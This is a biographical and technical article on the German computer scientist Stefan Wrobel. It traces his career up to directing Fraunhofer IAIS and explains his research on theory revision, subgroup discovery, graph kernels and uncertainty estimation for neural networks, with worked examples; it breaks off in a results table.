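# Stefan Wrobel: from machine learning research to directing Fraunhofer IAIS

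## Studies, doctorate and posts up to the Bonn chair

Stefan Wrobel is a German computer scientist who works on machine learning and the analysis of large data collections. He holds a chair of computer science at the University of Bonn and heads the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS) in nearby Sankt Augustin. He also co-directs the Lamarr Institute, a permanent German centre for AI research. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Stefan Wrobel*, lists papers from 1987 to 2025. The German Informatics Society has honoured him as one of the formative minds in the history of German AI, according to *Prof. Dr. Stefan Wrobel*, its speaker's page for its 2021 conference. Most biographies of him come from institutions that employ or honour him, which affects how far their dates and praise can be relied on.

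### Machine learning and knowledge discovery

Machine learning means building programs that improve at a task by finding regularities in examples. A bank that wants to catch fraudulent payments could have a programmer write down the warning signs. With machine learning, the bank instead gives a program thousands of past payments, each labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, and the program computes which combinations of amount, time and place are associated with fraud. The result is judged by how well it works on new payments.

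Wrobel leaves open whether examples are the best teaching material. In *Beeindruckende Forschung. Eindrucksvolle Kunst* (2024), a brochure of interviews with new members of the state academy, the Nordrhein-Westfälische Akademie der Wissenschaften und der Künste, he remarked that people learn from courses and books as well as from data, and that researchers now have to find out whether machines need such structured teaching too.

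Knowledge discovery is the search of large data collections for patterns that are valid, new and useful. Unlike the bank in the example, an analyst doing knowledge discovery often does not know what to look for, and may only want to know whether anything in the customer records deserves attention. Klösgen (1999), in *Experiences with Knowledge Discovery Paradigms*, described knowledge discovery informally as "large scale search for interesting patterns in databases". A knowledge discovery system therefore needs a definition of a pattern, a way of searching through the possible patterns, and a measure of how interesting each one is. The measure is the most difficult of the three, because the analyst may learn nothing from a true pattern.

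Much of the work in knowledge discovery lies outside the learning step. On its project page *MiningMart*, TU Dortmund's AI group describes a chain in which people have to find, assemble, understand and transform the data before any algorithm can run. Afterwards they have to apply the learned model to new data, prepared in the same way. The group reserves "data mining" for the learning step, while others use it for the whole chain. The terms "data mining" and "knowledge discovery" often appear side by side, as in the title of Wrobel's 1998 article "Data Mining und Wissensentdeckung in Datenbanken" (data mining and knowledge discovery in databases).

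### The GMD, the Fraunhofer Society and the joint appointment

Two research organisations matter for Wrobel's path. The GMD (German National Research Center for Information Technology) was based in Sankt Augustin, and Klösgen was one of its researchers. In 2001 it merged into the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large organisation for applied research, founded in 1949, whose institutes earn part of their income from contracts with companies and public bodies. According to the Fraunhofer IAIS press release *Ausgezeichnet* (2022), the Society had 76 institutes and research units, more than 30,000 staff and a yearly research volume of 2.9 billion euros, 2.5 billion of it contract research.

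German universities and research institutes often fill senior posts through joint appointments, in which one person holds both a university chair and a post at the institute. The university gains a professor with a large applied laboratory close by, and the institute gains a director with access to students and doctoral candidates. This access matters a good deal to Fraunhofer institutes because they do not award doctorates themselves.

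Fraunhofer still combines institute leadership posts with university professorships. Wenke Weinreich became second director of its institute for photonic microsystems and at the same time took a professorship at the Dresden University of Technology (Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, *Fraunhofer IPMS Appoints Wenke Weinreich as Second Director*, 2026). In Darmstadt, Michael Sedlmair joined the leadership of the institute for computer graphics and took the chair of visual computing at the technical university (Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, *Fraunhofer IGD expands its institute management team*, 2026).

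The University of Bonn's page *Prof. Dr. Stefan Wrobel*, which has his fullest CV, describes his post as a joint position at Bonn and Fraunhofer IAIS. Neither institution's biography of him includes details of how the two divide his time or his salary.

### From Bonn to Atlanta and Berlin

The dates in this table come from the Bonn CV. The Fraunhofer IAIS press release names the same cities but leaves out Dialogis and gives a date only for the 2002 move. An institute's press office would normally work from the director's own CV, so the agreement does little to confirm the CV.

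| Years | Institution | Post or degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1983 | University of Bonn | Student of computer science |
| 1983–1986 | Georgia Institute of Technology, Atlanta | Research assistant; master's degree, exact year not established |
| 1986–1989 | Technical University of Berlin | Researcher |
| From 1989 | GMD, Sankt Augustin | Researcher, later project leader and head of the machine learning group; dates of promotion and departure not established |
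| 1993 | University of Dortmund | Doctorate |
| 1996 | Dialogis Software and Services GmbH | Co-founder and technical director; end date not established |
| 1998–2002 | University of Magdeburg | Professor of practical computer science |
| From April 2002 | University of Bonn | Professor of computer science |
| 2002–June 2006 | Fraunhofer Institute for Autonomous Intelligent Systems, Sankt Augustin | Institute director |

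Wrobel spent two years at Bonn and seems to have left without a final degree, since his CV lists none from there. He then moved to the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta, where he worked as a research assistant and took a Master of Science in computer science, specialising in artificial intelligence.

By his own account, Georgia Tech is also where he decided on research. He told the Nordrhein-Westfälische Akademie der Wissenschaften und der Künste that he and a fellow student programmed at night "um die Wette" (racing each other) and built a spoken-dialogue system. He recalled that it fascinated him that machines could do such intelligent things, that he wanted to find out how that worked, and that he knew at that moment he would go into research. He told the story about forty years later without naming the student or the year, and dblp lists no publication of his from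 Atlanta, so the anecdote rests on his memory alone. In the same interview he recalled a school holiday job in which he fetched dusty files from a company's cellar and compared handwritten figures with the ledger, wondering whether there was a more efficient method.

For the next three years, Fraunhofer IAIS and the Lamarr Institute's *Prof. Dr. Stefan Wrobel* give only "Berlin"; the Bonn CV alone identifies the employer as the Technical University of Berlin. Some circumstantial evidence supports the CV. Katharina Morik, who later supervised Wrobel's doctorate, completed her habilitation, the traditional German qualification for a professorship, at that university in 1988, if the short biography in DeepAI's *Katharina Morik* is right. This is not strong support, because DeepAI collects such profiles from elsewhere. Wrobel's 1987 chapter "Demand-Driven Concept Formation" is better evidence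 of an early connection with Morik. It appeared in *Knowledge Representation and Organization in Machine Learning*, and TU Dortmund names her as the editor in its list of the AI group's books.

That chapter is one of four papers that dblp lists for him from 1987 and 1988, all as sole author. Its title resembles the subtitle of his later dissertation, "a demand driven approach to representation change". The ideas behind his doctorate therefore go back to his Berlin years, though he submitted the thesis elsewhere.

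### Sankt Augustin and the Dortmund doctorate

In 1989 Wrobel took a research post at the GMD, a research centre in Sankt Augustin. He stayed there for most of the following decade, leading projects and then the machine learning group. In 1993 he received a doctorate in natural sciences from the University of Dortmund, now TU Dortmund, for a thesis on how a learning system can form new concepts and revise its existing knowledge.

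The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Stefan Wrobel* lists two advisers, first Morik and then Wolfgang Wahlster, an AI researcher from Saarbrücken. The project is an online database of doctorates that accepts additions and corrections from its readers, and it has gaps. It lists only one doctoral student for Wrobel, which is hard to believe of someone who has been a professor since 1998. Its record of his own degree is reliable enough, since the thesis title matches that of the 240-page book that Kluwer published in 1994, and dblp also connects the book with Dortmund.

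Only the database entry supports Wahlster's role, but there is more evidence for Morik's. According to DeepAI, she founded Dortmund's chair of artificial intelligence in 1991, which would explain why Wrobel, who worked near Bonn, took his doctorate there. She and Wrobel also published a book, *Knowledge Acquisition and Machine Learning*, with Jörg-Uwe Kietz and Werner Emde in the year of his doctorate.

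### Dialogis

Wrobel's CV at the University of Bonn lists him as co-founder and technical director of Dialogis Software and Services GmbH in 1996. A CV is self-reported, but the firm certainly existed and sold software from GMD research. *Descartes and Kepler for Spatial Data Mining* (Andrienko, Andrienko et al., 2000) describes two GMD systems and refers readers to Dialogis for the product versions.

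Kepler was a data mining program that took an analyst through the whole process, from reading in the data to displaying the results as decision trees, rules or groups. Other researchers could plug in new methods through its open interface. Descartes designed a suitable map for the data an analyst chose, and the analyst could then manipulate the display to show how the values varied from place to place. The GMD group had made a first link between the two programs, so that a pattern found in Kepler could appear on a map in Descartes, where an analyst would notice much sooner that, for example, all the odd cases lay along one river.

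Besides helping to found the company that sold Kepler, Wrobel probably helped to design the product, although Andrienko and colleagues do not mention him. In 1996, the year the firm was founded, he published a conference paper called "Extensibility in Data Mining Systems", and extensibility is exactly what Kepler's plug-in interface offered. One of his three co-authors, Dietrich Wettschereck, also co-wrote the 2000 article, which had four authors. It is not established how long Wrobel remained technical director, who else founded the firm or what became of it after 2000.

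### Magdeburg and the call of 2002

In 1998 Wrobel became professor of practical computer science at Otto von Guericke University in Magdeburg, where he led a group on knowledge discovery and machine learning. In Germany, "practical" computer science covers programming, databases and software systems, as distinct from theory or hardware.

The move shows in his publications. dblp lists nine conference and workshop papers by him from 1987 to 1997, six of them without a co-author, and twenty from 1998 to 2002, only three of them without one. Two of those three are one-page abstracts with the same title, and some of the 2002 papers may date from his first months in Bonn, so the count slightly overstates his output at Magdeburg. Still, he had plainly gone from writing by himself to running a group. Tobias Scheffer, Susanne Hoche and Mark-A. Krogel first appear as co-authors in 2000 or 2001. Tamás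 Horváth, who first appears in 1998, was still writing papers with him in 2025.

In 2002 Wrobel accepted a *Ruf*, or call, the offer a German university makes to the person it wants for a chair. Fraunhofer IAIS describes it as one call "nach Bonn und Sankt Augustin" (to Bonn and Sankt Augustin). He took up the Bonn professorship in April and became a director of the Fraunhofer Institute for Autonomous Intelligent Systems the same year.

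This was largely a return for him, since he had begun his studies at Bonn in 1981 and had worked in Sankt Augustin until the late 1990s, when the research centre there was still the GMD. Some of the staff had stayed on through the merger. Alexandr Savinov, a GMD contact for the Kepler and Descartes work in January 2000, later wrote a paper with May at the Fraunhofer institute that Wrobel helped to direct. *An integrated platform for spatial data mining and interactive visual analysis* still combined data mining with maps. Wrobel remained a director until the institute became part of the new Fraunhofer IAIS in the summer of 2006.

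## Early research: forming new concepts and finding unusual subgroups

Much of Wrobel's work up to 1994 dealt with what a learning program should do when one of its rules turns out to be wrong. This work belongs to inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which both the data and the learned rules are logical statements about objects and their relations, such as "Anna is a technician" or "every technician may open the switching system". Logicians call a set of such statements a theory, and theory revision means changing the set after it has led to a false conclusion.

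### From exceptions to a new concept

The switching system is close to a real case. Wrobel's *On the proper definition of minimality in specialization and theory revision* (1993) describes an application, developed with Alcatel Alsthom Recherche in Paris, in which his method revised telecommunications access rules that had assigned access wrongly. The people and conditions below are invented to show the steps.

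An administrator tells the program that Anna, though a technician, must not have access. The program adds an exception list to the rule and puts Anna on it, and later adds Ben and Carla. The rule now gives the right answer for everyone known so far, but the list doesn't help decide whether the next technician hired should have access, and it could keep growing.

The user therefore sets what Wrobel calls a plausibility criterion, which determines when an exception list is too long. The program then searches for an extra condition that holds for the ordinary technicians but not for the three exceptions. If the vocabulary already contains one, such as "permanent employee", the program adds it to the rule in place of the list. Otherwise, the program treats the exceptions and the ordinary cases as two sets of examples and looks for a description that separates them. It might find that all three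 exceptions work for outside firms and lack a security clearance. The theory had no term for this combination, so the program adds one that the rule can then use.

Concept formation means inventing a category that the vocabulary lacked. Wrobel called his version demand-driven because the program invents a category only where a failing rule needs one. Some such restriction is necessary, since even twenty technicians can form more than a million different subsets, nearly all of them useless as concepts. In *Introduction* (1994), the opening chapter of the book based on his thesis, Wrobel noted that he used "concept formation" more broadly than researchers who also required the new concepts to form a hierarchy. He also mentioned that the system had called its new concept simply "concept1"; the user had to recognise what the program had found and supply the proper name.

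Wrobel's Berlin chapter on demand-driven concept formation (dated 1989, not 1987, in his own reference list) describes work on BLIP, a program that already kept exception lists. BLIP often missed some of the possible repairs and could correct only one false conclusion at a time. Its successor, MOBAL, included a knowledge revision tool called KRT that fixed both problems. The word "Interactive" in the title of Wrobel's journal article from the same period, *Concept Formation During Interactive Theory Revision* (1994), refers to the user's role.

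### What counts as a minimal change

When a program's rules lead to a false conclusion, there are usually several ways to correct them, and the program should discard as little of its knowledge as possible. Wrobel's 1993 paper examines what "as little as possible" means when a theory contains many connected rules.

Stephen Muggleton and Michael Bain had proposed correcting a theory that implies a false statement by replacing it with the most general theory that follows from it and does not imply that statement. Wrobel showed that this amounts to working on the theory's closure, the set of all statements that follow from it. The closure is generally infinite, and there is no general way to tell whether a finite set of rules could represent the result. The method also does not take into account which statements depended on which. If the program withdraws "Anna is a technician", it may keep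 "Anna may open the switching system", although the second statement depended entirely on the first.

The strangest consequence, known by the German name *Besserwisser* (know-it-all), is that correcting a single claim leaves the program with a theory that implies either the truth or the falsity of every proposition. Suppose a theory implies "Anna is a technician". Its closure then also contains "Anna is a technician or it is raining" and "Anna is a technician or it is not raining". Together these two imply that Anna is a technician, so removing that claim requires removing one of them. The method keeps the other because it removes as little as possible. When "Anna is not a technician" is then added, the remaining statement implies either that it is raining or that it is not. The same happens with every other proposition.

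Wrobel's alternative works on the statements explicitly written in the theory. A revised theory may contain only old statements and more specific versions of them. It must not imply anything new, must no longer imply the false statement, and must stay the same if it never implied that statement. Logically equivalent corrections must have the same effect. Finally, if the withdrawn statement turns out to be true, adding it back must restore every conclusion the theory had before. Wrobel adapted these six requirements from work on belief change by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors and the computer scientist Bernhard Nebel.

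The paper's small example has one fact and one rule. In terms of the access case, these are "Anna is a technician" and "every technician may open the switching system". To withdraw the conclusion that Anna may open it, the program can either keep the fact and exempt Anna from the rule, or keep the rule and weaken the fact to "if Anna may open the switching system, she is a technician". The weakened fact meets the last requirement because restoring Anna's access also restores the fact that she is a technician. KRT ranks such repairs by how much confidence the user has placed in the affected statements and proposes the one that loses the least.

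The program also has to look at each use of a rule separately. For example, a theory might include the rules that everyone has clearance and that Anna may enter the vault if she and Ben both have clearance. Exempting either Anna or Ben from the first rule is enough to keep Anna out. A program that could only keep or restrict the rule as a whole would exempt both, which is more than necessary.

Wrobel proved that his procedure yields the most general theory that meets the six requirements. He was less sure that users need all of them. He conceded that the statements that make recovery possible are largely uninteresting unless the withdrawn claim comes back, and he called the plausibility criterion "only a rudimentary answer" to the question of when a shorter theory is worth a larger change. His proof covers only a single revision. A later conference paper, *The role of default representations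 in incremental learning*, improved on his procedure with one that remains minimal over a sequence of revisions.

### Unusual subgroups in linked tables

By 1997 Wrobel was applying the logical notation to databases. Subgroup discovery is the search for describable parts of a population in which some property is unusually common or rare. Klösgen's program Explora already did this for data in a single table, but a hospital database has separate tables for patients, treatments and hospitals. Joining them can produce an unmanageably large table. In *An Algorithm for Multi-relational Discovery of Subgroups* (1997), Wrobel presented MIDOS, a program that searches the linked tables directly. His example of a possible finding was that patients who had once been treated in a small hospital were significantly more likely to suffer complications.

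The analyst first chooses the table whose entries form the population, here the patients. MIDOS starts with a description that covers all patients and makes it more specific step by step. Each step either adds a condition, such as an age range, or brings in another table through a link that the analyst has declared, such as the patient number in the treatment table. Two such links lead from patients through treatments to hospitals, where the program can add the condition "small". Each patient counts once, regardless of the number of treatments. Because links can form loops, the analyst limits the length of the path.

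MIDOS scores each description and keeps the *k* best, where the analyst sets *k*. It orders the steps so that it generates each description only once, which saves computation and lets several processors search different branches without repeating each other's work.

The score has to weigh size against unusualness. A common family of measures is

q = g^a (p − p0),

where g is the subgroup's share of the population, p the rate of the property inside it and p0 the overall rate. The exponent a determines how much size matters. For an illustration, let 100 of 1,000 customers respond to an offer, so that p0 is 0.1.

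| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 400 |
| Responders | 20 | 80 |
| Share g | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Rate p | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Score with a = 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| Score with a = 1 | 0.015 | 0.040 |

The small group with the high rate scores slightly higher when a = 0.5, but the large group scores much higher when a = 1. The 1997 paper uses a = 1 and gives a score of zero to any group below a minimum size, so MIDOS favours large groups that differ moderately from the rest.

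Pruning is harder here than in many other searches because a more specific group can score higher than the group it came from, so a poor score does not justify abandoning a branch. MIDOS instead computes an optimistic estimate, an upper limit on the score of any refinement of the group, and skips the branch if this limit is below the lowest score on the current list. For group A with a = 0.5, the best conceivable refinement consists of exactly the 20 responders. Its share is 0.02 and its rate is 1, so its score is √0.02 × 0.9, or about 0.127. If the list already holds *k* groups with scores above 0.127, MIDOS can skip all refinements of A.

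Wrobel used a cruder upper bound, g(1 − p0), which treats all members of the group as if they might be responders. MIDOS also drops every branch that falls below the minimum size, since refinements can only be smaller. The printed algorithm appears to contain a slip. It discards every group with a score of zero, including groups that are large enough but have exactly the average rate, even though their refinements could still be unusual.

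The paper reports no experiments. It ends with a plan to use MIDOS on a medical database of six tables, and Wrobel stated that precise proofs of the speed-up and the error bounds were still missing. Others first adopted his definition of the task. Železný and Lavrač (2006) define relational subgroup discovery as in MIDOS, and *Decision Support Through Subgroup Discovery* (2004) cites Wrobel for the same definition. One subgroup in the 2004 paper links coronary heart disease with being over 63 and having a body mass index above 25, which a general practitioner can use to pick out patients. Nada Lavrač co-wrote both papers and had edited a conference volume with Wrobel in 1995, so they are not entirely independent evidence of his influence.

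### Estimating scores from samples

Even with pruning, MIDOS has to score every group it visits, and each score is slow to compute on a large database. The 1997 paper therefore proposed estimating the rates from random samples. With a sample of s cases, the chance that an estimated rate exceeds the true one by ε or more is at most e^(−2sε²). For an error of five percentage points and a risk of 1 percent, about 920 cases are enough, regardless of the database's size. Keeping the total risk at 1 percent over 10,000 groups requires about 2,760 cases.

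Linked tables complicate the sampling. If a program picks a random patient and then one of that patient's treatments at random, a patient's only treatment is ten times as likely to be picked as any one treatment of a patient who has had ten. Wrobel corrected this with a technique from database research, rejecting some of the draws so that every combination is equally likely.

The sample size in this calculation is fixed in advance for the worst case. Tobias Scheffer, then a member of Wrobel's group in Magdeburg, worked with him on a method that sets the sample size as it runs. dblp lists four papers by the two on sampling for pattern discovery between 2000 and 2002. The fullest is Scheffer and Wrobel (2002), *Finding the Most Interesting Patterns in a Database Quickly*. The user chooses how far the results may fall short of the true best groups and the acceptable risk of exceeding that shortfall.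 The algorithm draws examples in small batches and updates each candidate's estimated score and margin of error. It returns a candidate as soon as it is clearly among the best and discards any that clearly cannot be.

The program can stop early because most candidates are easy to judge. It can reject a group with an average response rate after a modest number of examples. With a = 0.5, groups A and B are only 0.004 apart, so the program would need a very large sample to rank them reliably. But an analyst who tolerates a shortfall of 0.01 can accept either group without ranking them.

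Earlier sampling methods chose a single best candidate and required a score that is an average over the examples. With a = 1 and a known overall rate, the subgroup score is such an average, because each responder in the group contributes 0.9, each non-responder in it −0.1, and everyone else 0. For group A this gives (18 − 3)/1,000, the 0.015 in the table. With a = 0.5, the score involves a square root and can't be written as such an average. The new algorithm works for any score whose estimation error has a known bound. Scheffer and Wrobel also proved that for one popular class of scores without such a bound, no sampling algorithm can give the guarantee.

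Scheffer and Wrobel reported in *Incremental Maximization of Non-Instance-Averaging Utility Functions with Applications to Knowledge Discovery Problems* (2001) that, in experiments on two real-world domains, the method could be orders of magnitude faster than sampling with a fixed size. This speedup applies to favourable cases and is relative to other sampling, so it does not show how the method compares with a well-pruned search of the full data. The method also led to a patent, with a first application in August 2000, and the European Patent Office's *Finding the Most Interesting Patterns in a Database Quickly* (2006) records the grant.

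### Tighter ceilings

In 2008, Wrobel returned to exhaustive search with Grosskreutz and Rüping, two colleagues at Fraunhofer IAIS. In *Tight Optimistic Estimates for Fast Subgroup Discovery*, they called a ceiling tight if some subset of the group's members would reach it, whether or not any description picks out that subset. Wrobel's 1997 ceiling is not tight. The tight ceiling is gp(1 − p0), which counts only the responders the group really has.

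In the customer example with a = 1, the old ceiling for group A is 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045. This is higher than group B's score of 0.040, so a program looking for the single best group would still have to search the whole branch below A. The tight ceiling is 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.018, which is lower than B's score, so the program can skip that branch.

The paper also covers properties with more than two values, such as low, medium and high prescription costs. The usual scores for such data are convex functions, which reach their maximum at a corner of the permitted range, so the best subset contains either all or none of the members of each class. With c classes there are 2^c combinations to check, which is 8 for three classes and more than half a million for nineteen. Grosskreutz and colleagues therefore added approximate ceilings that consider only a few classes at a time.

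They tested the ceilings on five datasets, from 683 soybean records to 60,488 medical prescriptions, and searched each for the 100 best groups. Compared with a search without ceilings, which was essentially the fastest exhaustive method then known, even the simplest versions cut the running time by a factor of about ten once descriptions could contain two to four conditions. The gain grew with longer descriptions. On the only two-class dataset, which covered mushrooms, they compared the tight ceiling only with no ceiling, so the experiments do not show how much it improved on Wrobel's older one.

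More exact upper bounds did not always reduce running time. The table gives running times across 248 experiments, relative to the simplest approximation, which considers one class at a time.

| Classes considered together | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 93% | 113% |
| 3 | 21% | 69% | 118% |
| 4 | 3% | 63% | 135% |
| All (tight) | 1% | 847% | 3,640% |

The tight ceiling always left the fewest groups to examine, but with many classes, computing it took more time than it saved. On the soybean data, with nineteen classes, it was the fastest option only when the program kept its data on disk, where examining a group is slow. Grosskreutz and colleagues recommended four classes at a time as a safe choice in most situations.

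### Chance findings

A faster search also tests more groups, and some of them will look unusual by chance. The soybean data have 35 attributes, which give 52,360 combinations of four, and each combination yields several descriptions because the attributes can take different values. If none of the attributes were related to the class, a test with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would flag about fifty of every 52,360 descriptions.

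This objection would not rule out groups A and B. A random group of 50 customers should contain about five responders, give or take two, and A has 20. Small groups are more likely to look unusual by chance. A group of five with three responders has a response rate of 60 percent, but nearly one in a hundred random groups of five would have at least that many. The minimum size in MIDOS removes many such cases, but neither the 1997 paper nor the 2008 one adjusts its scores for the number of groups tested. Sampling from a database does not solve the problem either, because the guarantee covers only the best groups in that database, and next year's customers may behave differently.

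An analyst can hold back part of the data and check whether a group found in the rest is still unusual there. The analyst can also build a significance test into the search. *SubROC* (2025) is a method for finding the kinds of cases on which a classification program does especially well or badly. It combines significance testing with tight optimistic estimates and removes groups that largely repeat one another.

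## Research at the University of Bonn since 2002

Since he came to Bonn, Wrobel has published almost entirely with co-authors. For 2003 to 2025, dblp lists only two items by him alone, a three-page article from 2006 and a one-page conference abstract from 2014. His name usually comes last in the list of authors, the position many computer science groups give to the head of the group. The papers seldom show who did what, so his own share in the team results below is mostly not established.

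### The chair, the group and b-it

Wrobel's chair shares its name, Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, with the Fraunhofer institute he directs. He and Christian Bauckhage lead the chair's Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Lab. According to the University of Bonn's *Our Group*, the university's computer science department and Fraunhofer IAIS jointly support the chair. Doctoral students can therefore belong to several institutions at once. The title page of Neumann's Bonn thesis, *Learning with Graphs Using Kernels from Propagated Information*, which had Wrobel as first examiner, lists addresses at Fraunhofer IAIS, the university's computer science institute and b-it.

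The last of these, the Bonn-Aachen International Center for Information Technology (b-it), offers selective master's programmes in English, with practical work at Fraunhofer institutes. The University of Bonn, RWTH Aachen University, the Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences and the Fraunhofer Society run it together. According to b-it, a foundation with an endowment of 56 million euros supports it. Wrobel was not one of its three founding directors. According to the Lamarr Institute, he has been a director since 2014. He is now managing director (the University of Bonn uses the title "executive director"), but the year he took that post is not established.

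In August 2005 the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in the field, met in Bonn, and Wrobel edited its proceedings with Luc De Raedt. The DFG, Germany's main public funder of basic research, lists him as an applicant for a project on active learning, in which a program picks the examples that a person should label next. He takes part in PhenoRob, a research cluster on robotics for sustainable crop production.

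### Scoring the similarity of two graphs

A molecule is a graph in the mathematical sense, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. To predict which molecules will act against a virus, a learning program needs a way to compare them. A graph kernel is a function that scores how similar two graphs are. It works as if it turned each graph into a list of numbers, called features, then multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added up the products. The learning program needs only the scores, so nobody has to write out the lists, which may be infinitely long.

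Gärtner, Flach and Wrobel (2003), in *On Graph Kernels*, examined how much of a graph's structure such a score can capture. Ideally, any two graphs with different structures would have different features. The paper proves that a kernel with this property is at least as hard to compute as deciding whether two graphs are identical in structure, the graph isomorphism problem. The reason is short. For a kernel k and graphs G and H, the squared distance between the two feature lists is

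k(G,G) − 2k(G,H) + k(H,H).

If different structures always have different features, this distance is zero exactly when G and H have the same structure, so three scores would be enough to decide whether they do. In 2003 no known method could decide this for all graphs in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a fixed power of the graph's size.

A less ambitious kernel might count all the smaller graphs that two graphs have in common. Gärtner, Flach and Wrobel showed that computing this is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast general method. The reason is easier to see in a simplified case where the kernel k counts only connected subgraphs. If P_j is a chain of j nodes, the number of such chains inside G is k(P_j,G) − 2k(P_{j−1},G) + k(P_{j−2},G). When G has ten nodes, the result for j = 10 shows whether some route visits every node exactly once.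 Deciding whether such a route exists is a well-known NP-complete problem.

Counting walks, which may revisit nodes and edges, avoids this problem. A graph's adjacency matrix E has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The entries of Eⁿ give the number of n-step walks between each pair of nodes, and multiplying matrices is fast.

Counting the walks that two graphs share takes one more construction, the product graph. As *A survey on graph kernels* defines it, the product graph has one node for every pair of nodes with the same label, one from each graph. An edge joins two of these pairs if edges join their members in both original graphs. Each walk in the product graph corresponds to one walk in G and one in H. The kernel adds up all of them and gives a walk of n steps the weight λⁿ. With E now as the adjacency matrix of the product graph and I as the identity matrix,

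k(G,H) = sum of all entries of (I + λE + λ²E² + …) = sum of all entries of (I − λE)^(−1).

A single matrix inversion thus replaces an infinite count, provided λ is small enough for the sum to stay finite.

If two graphs each consist of a single unlabelled edge, one joining nodes 1 and 2 and the other joining a and b, their product graph has four nodes, 1a, 1b, 2a and 2b, and two edges, one joining 1a to 2b and the other joining 1b to 2a. Every node has exactly one neighbour, so there are four walks of every length. The kernel is therefore 4(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 4/(1 − λ), which is 8 when λ = 0.5.

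The unnormalized score depends heavily on graph size. At λ = 0.2, an edge scores 5 with itself, a triangle scores 45 with itself, and the two score 10 with each other. Dividing 10 by the square root of 5 × 45 gives a similarity of about 0.67, on a scale where identical graphs score 1. At λ = 0.5, the triangle would have no finite score.

The kernel can't distinguish all graphs, as expected of a fast method given the isomorphism result. For example, a ring of six unlabelled nodes and a pair of separate unlabelled triangles both have 6 × 2ⁿ walks of n steps. The kernel therefore gives both the same score with any third unlabelled graph, even though a chemist would easily tell them apart.

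Borgwardt and Yan (2008), in *Graph Mining and Graph Kernels*, list three further drawbacks. The first is running time, because two graphs of n nodes can have a product graph of n² nodes, and inverting its matrix takes on the order of n⁶ steps, or a trillion for n = 100. Vishwanathan and colleagues reduced this to n³ for unlabelled graphs in 2006. The second is tottering, in which walks go back and forth over the same edge. In the single-edge example, every walk of two or more steps does this, and these walks contribute 2 of the 8 points. The third is halting, in which large graphs force λ to be so small that long walks hardly count. *Subgraph Matching Kernels for Attributed Graphs* adds that walks are structurally simple, but also reports that an extended walk kernel succeeded in predicting protein function.

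Other researchers have used the paper widely. The University of Bristol's record lists 676 citations in Scopus, a commercial citation database. The idea of using walks probably came from Thomas Gärtner. *Graph Kernels*, a later article, traces the first kernels between graphs to the 2003 paper and to one Gärtner published alone in 2002. He received his doctorate at Bonn in 2005 with the thesis *Kernels for structured data*.

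### Rings and trees in molecules

In *Cyclic Pattern Kernels* (2004), Tamás Horváth, Gärtner and Wrobel proposed a kernel that suits molecules better. It compares simple cycles, which are closed rings that pass through each of their nodes once, and the trees formed by bridges, which are the edges outside all rings. The program converts every ring and tree into a text string, and two of them get the same string only if they have the same structure and labels. The score for two molecules is the number of different strings they share.

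Toluene and phenol, for example, both have a ring of six carbon atoms. A bridge leads from the ring to another carbon atom in toluene and to an oxygen atom in phenol. Without their hydrogen atoms, the two molecules share the ring but not the bridge, so their score is 1, while toluene compared with itself scores 2. The walk kernel would add up many walks around the ring to express the same resemblance.

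Horváth, Gärtner and Wrobel tested the cyclic kernel on NCI-HIV, a collection of molecules screened for activity against HIV. The kernel was quick to compute and predicted activity better than recent kernels based on substructures found in many of the molecules. Those kernels ignore rare rings, which the cyclic kernel counts like any others.

The method's weakness is that some graphs contain an exponential number of cycles. Horváth (2005) proposed using only the "relevant" cycles, a smaller set whose size typically grows with the cube of the number of nodes. On NCI-HIV, the predictions did not differ significantly from those made using all cycles. Both tests used this collection, so they support the method for drug-like molecules but do not show whether it works on other kinds of graph. Till Hendrik Schulz and Pascal Welke published two more graph kernels with Wrobel in 2022, one of them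 also with Horváth.

### Movement data

Gennady and Natalia Andrienko, who described the map program Descartes in 2000, were still writing with Wrobel two decades later. Their joint subject is visual analytics, which combines automatic analysis with interactive displays so that a person can judge the intermediate results. This is useful for movement data because position records from phones or cars contain only coordinates and times, so an analyst has to work out what a stop means. A map often makes that easier.

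A 2011 conference paper with Christophe Hurter and Salvatore Rinzivillo dealt with finding significant places in such records. As its title indicates, the analysis goes from tracks through events to places. In a traffic study, the events might be moments when cars slow to a crawl, and the places would be areas where many such moments cluster. The group also addressed the privacy problem this creates in a 2010 paper on anonymising movement data by generalising it. The book *Visual Analytics of Movement* followed in 2013, with Peter Bak and Daniel Keim as further co-authors, and a 2021 article applied related ideas to football tactics. The DFG paid for part of this research through a project on movement and event data.

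### Margins of error for neural networks

When a neural network estimates the distance to a pedestrian, the estimate should come with a margin of error. Some of the uncertainty comes from noise in the data and some from gaps in what the network has learned. A common technique for estimating it, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network and repeats the prediction. The spread of the results serves as the margin. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein Dropout*, a paper with Wrobel among its six authors, pointed out a flaw in how such networks learn. If y is the correct value, μ the average prediction and σ the spread, ordinary training minimises

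(μ − y)² + σ².

Training thus shrinks the spread even where the data are noisy and a wide margin would be right. The replacement is

(μ − y)² + [σ − √((μ − y)² + σ²)]².

The new formula comes from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution would have to shift and stretch to match another. Suppose the average prediction is off by 3 and the spread is 4. The old formula gives 25, which falls to 9 with no spread. The new one gives 10, which rises to 18 with no spread. On its own, the new formula's result would also keep improving as the spread widened. Sampling prevents this because training estimates the average prediction from only a few random sub-networks (five in most of the experiments), and a very wide spread makes that estimate erratic.

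Sicking and colleagues compared the method with eight others on 14 standard data sets. The table shows four of the nine methods. Calibration error measures how poorly the margins fit the actual errors. The last column gives the average ratio of the actual error to the estimated spread for the worst 1 percent of predictions, using test values from a range that was missing in training. The ideal ratio is about 2.9.

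| Method | Prediction error | Calibration error | Calibration error, shifted data | Worst 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein dropout | 0.421 | 0.501 | 0.763 | 7.3 |
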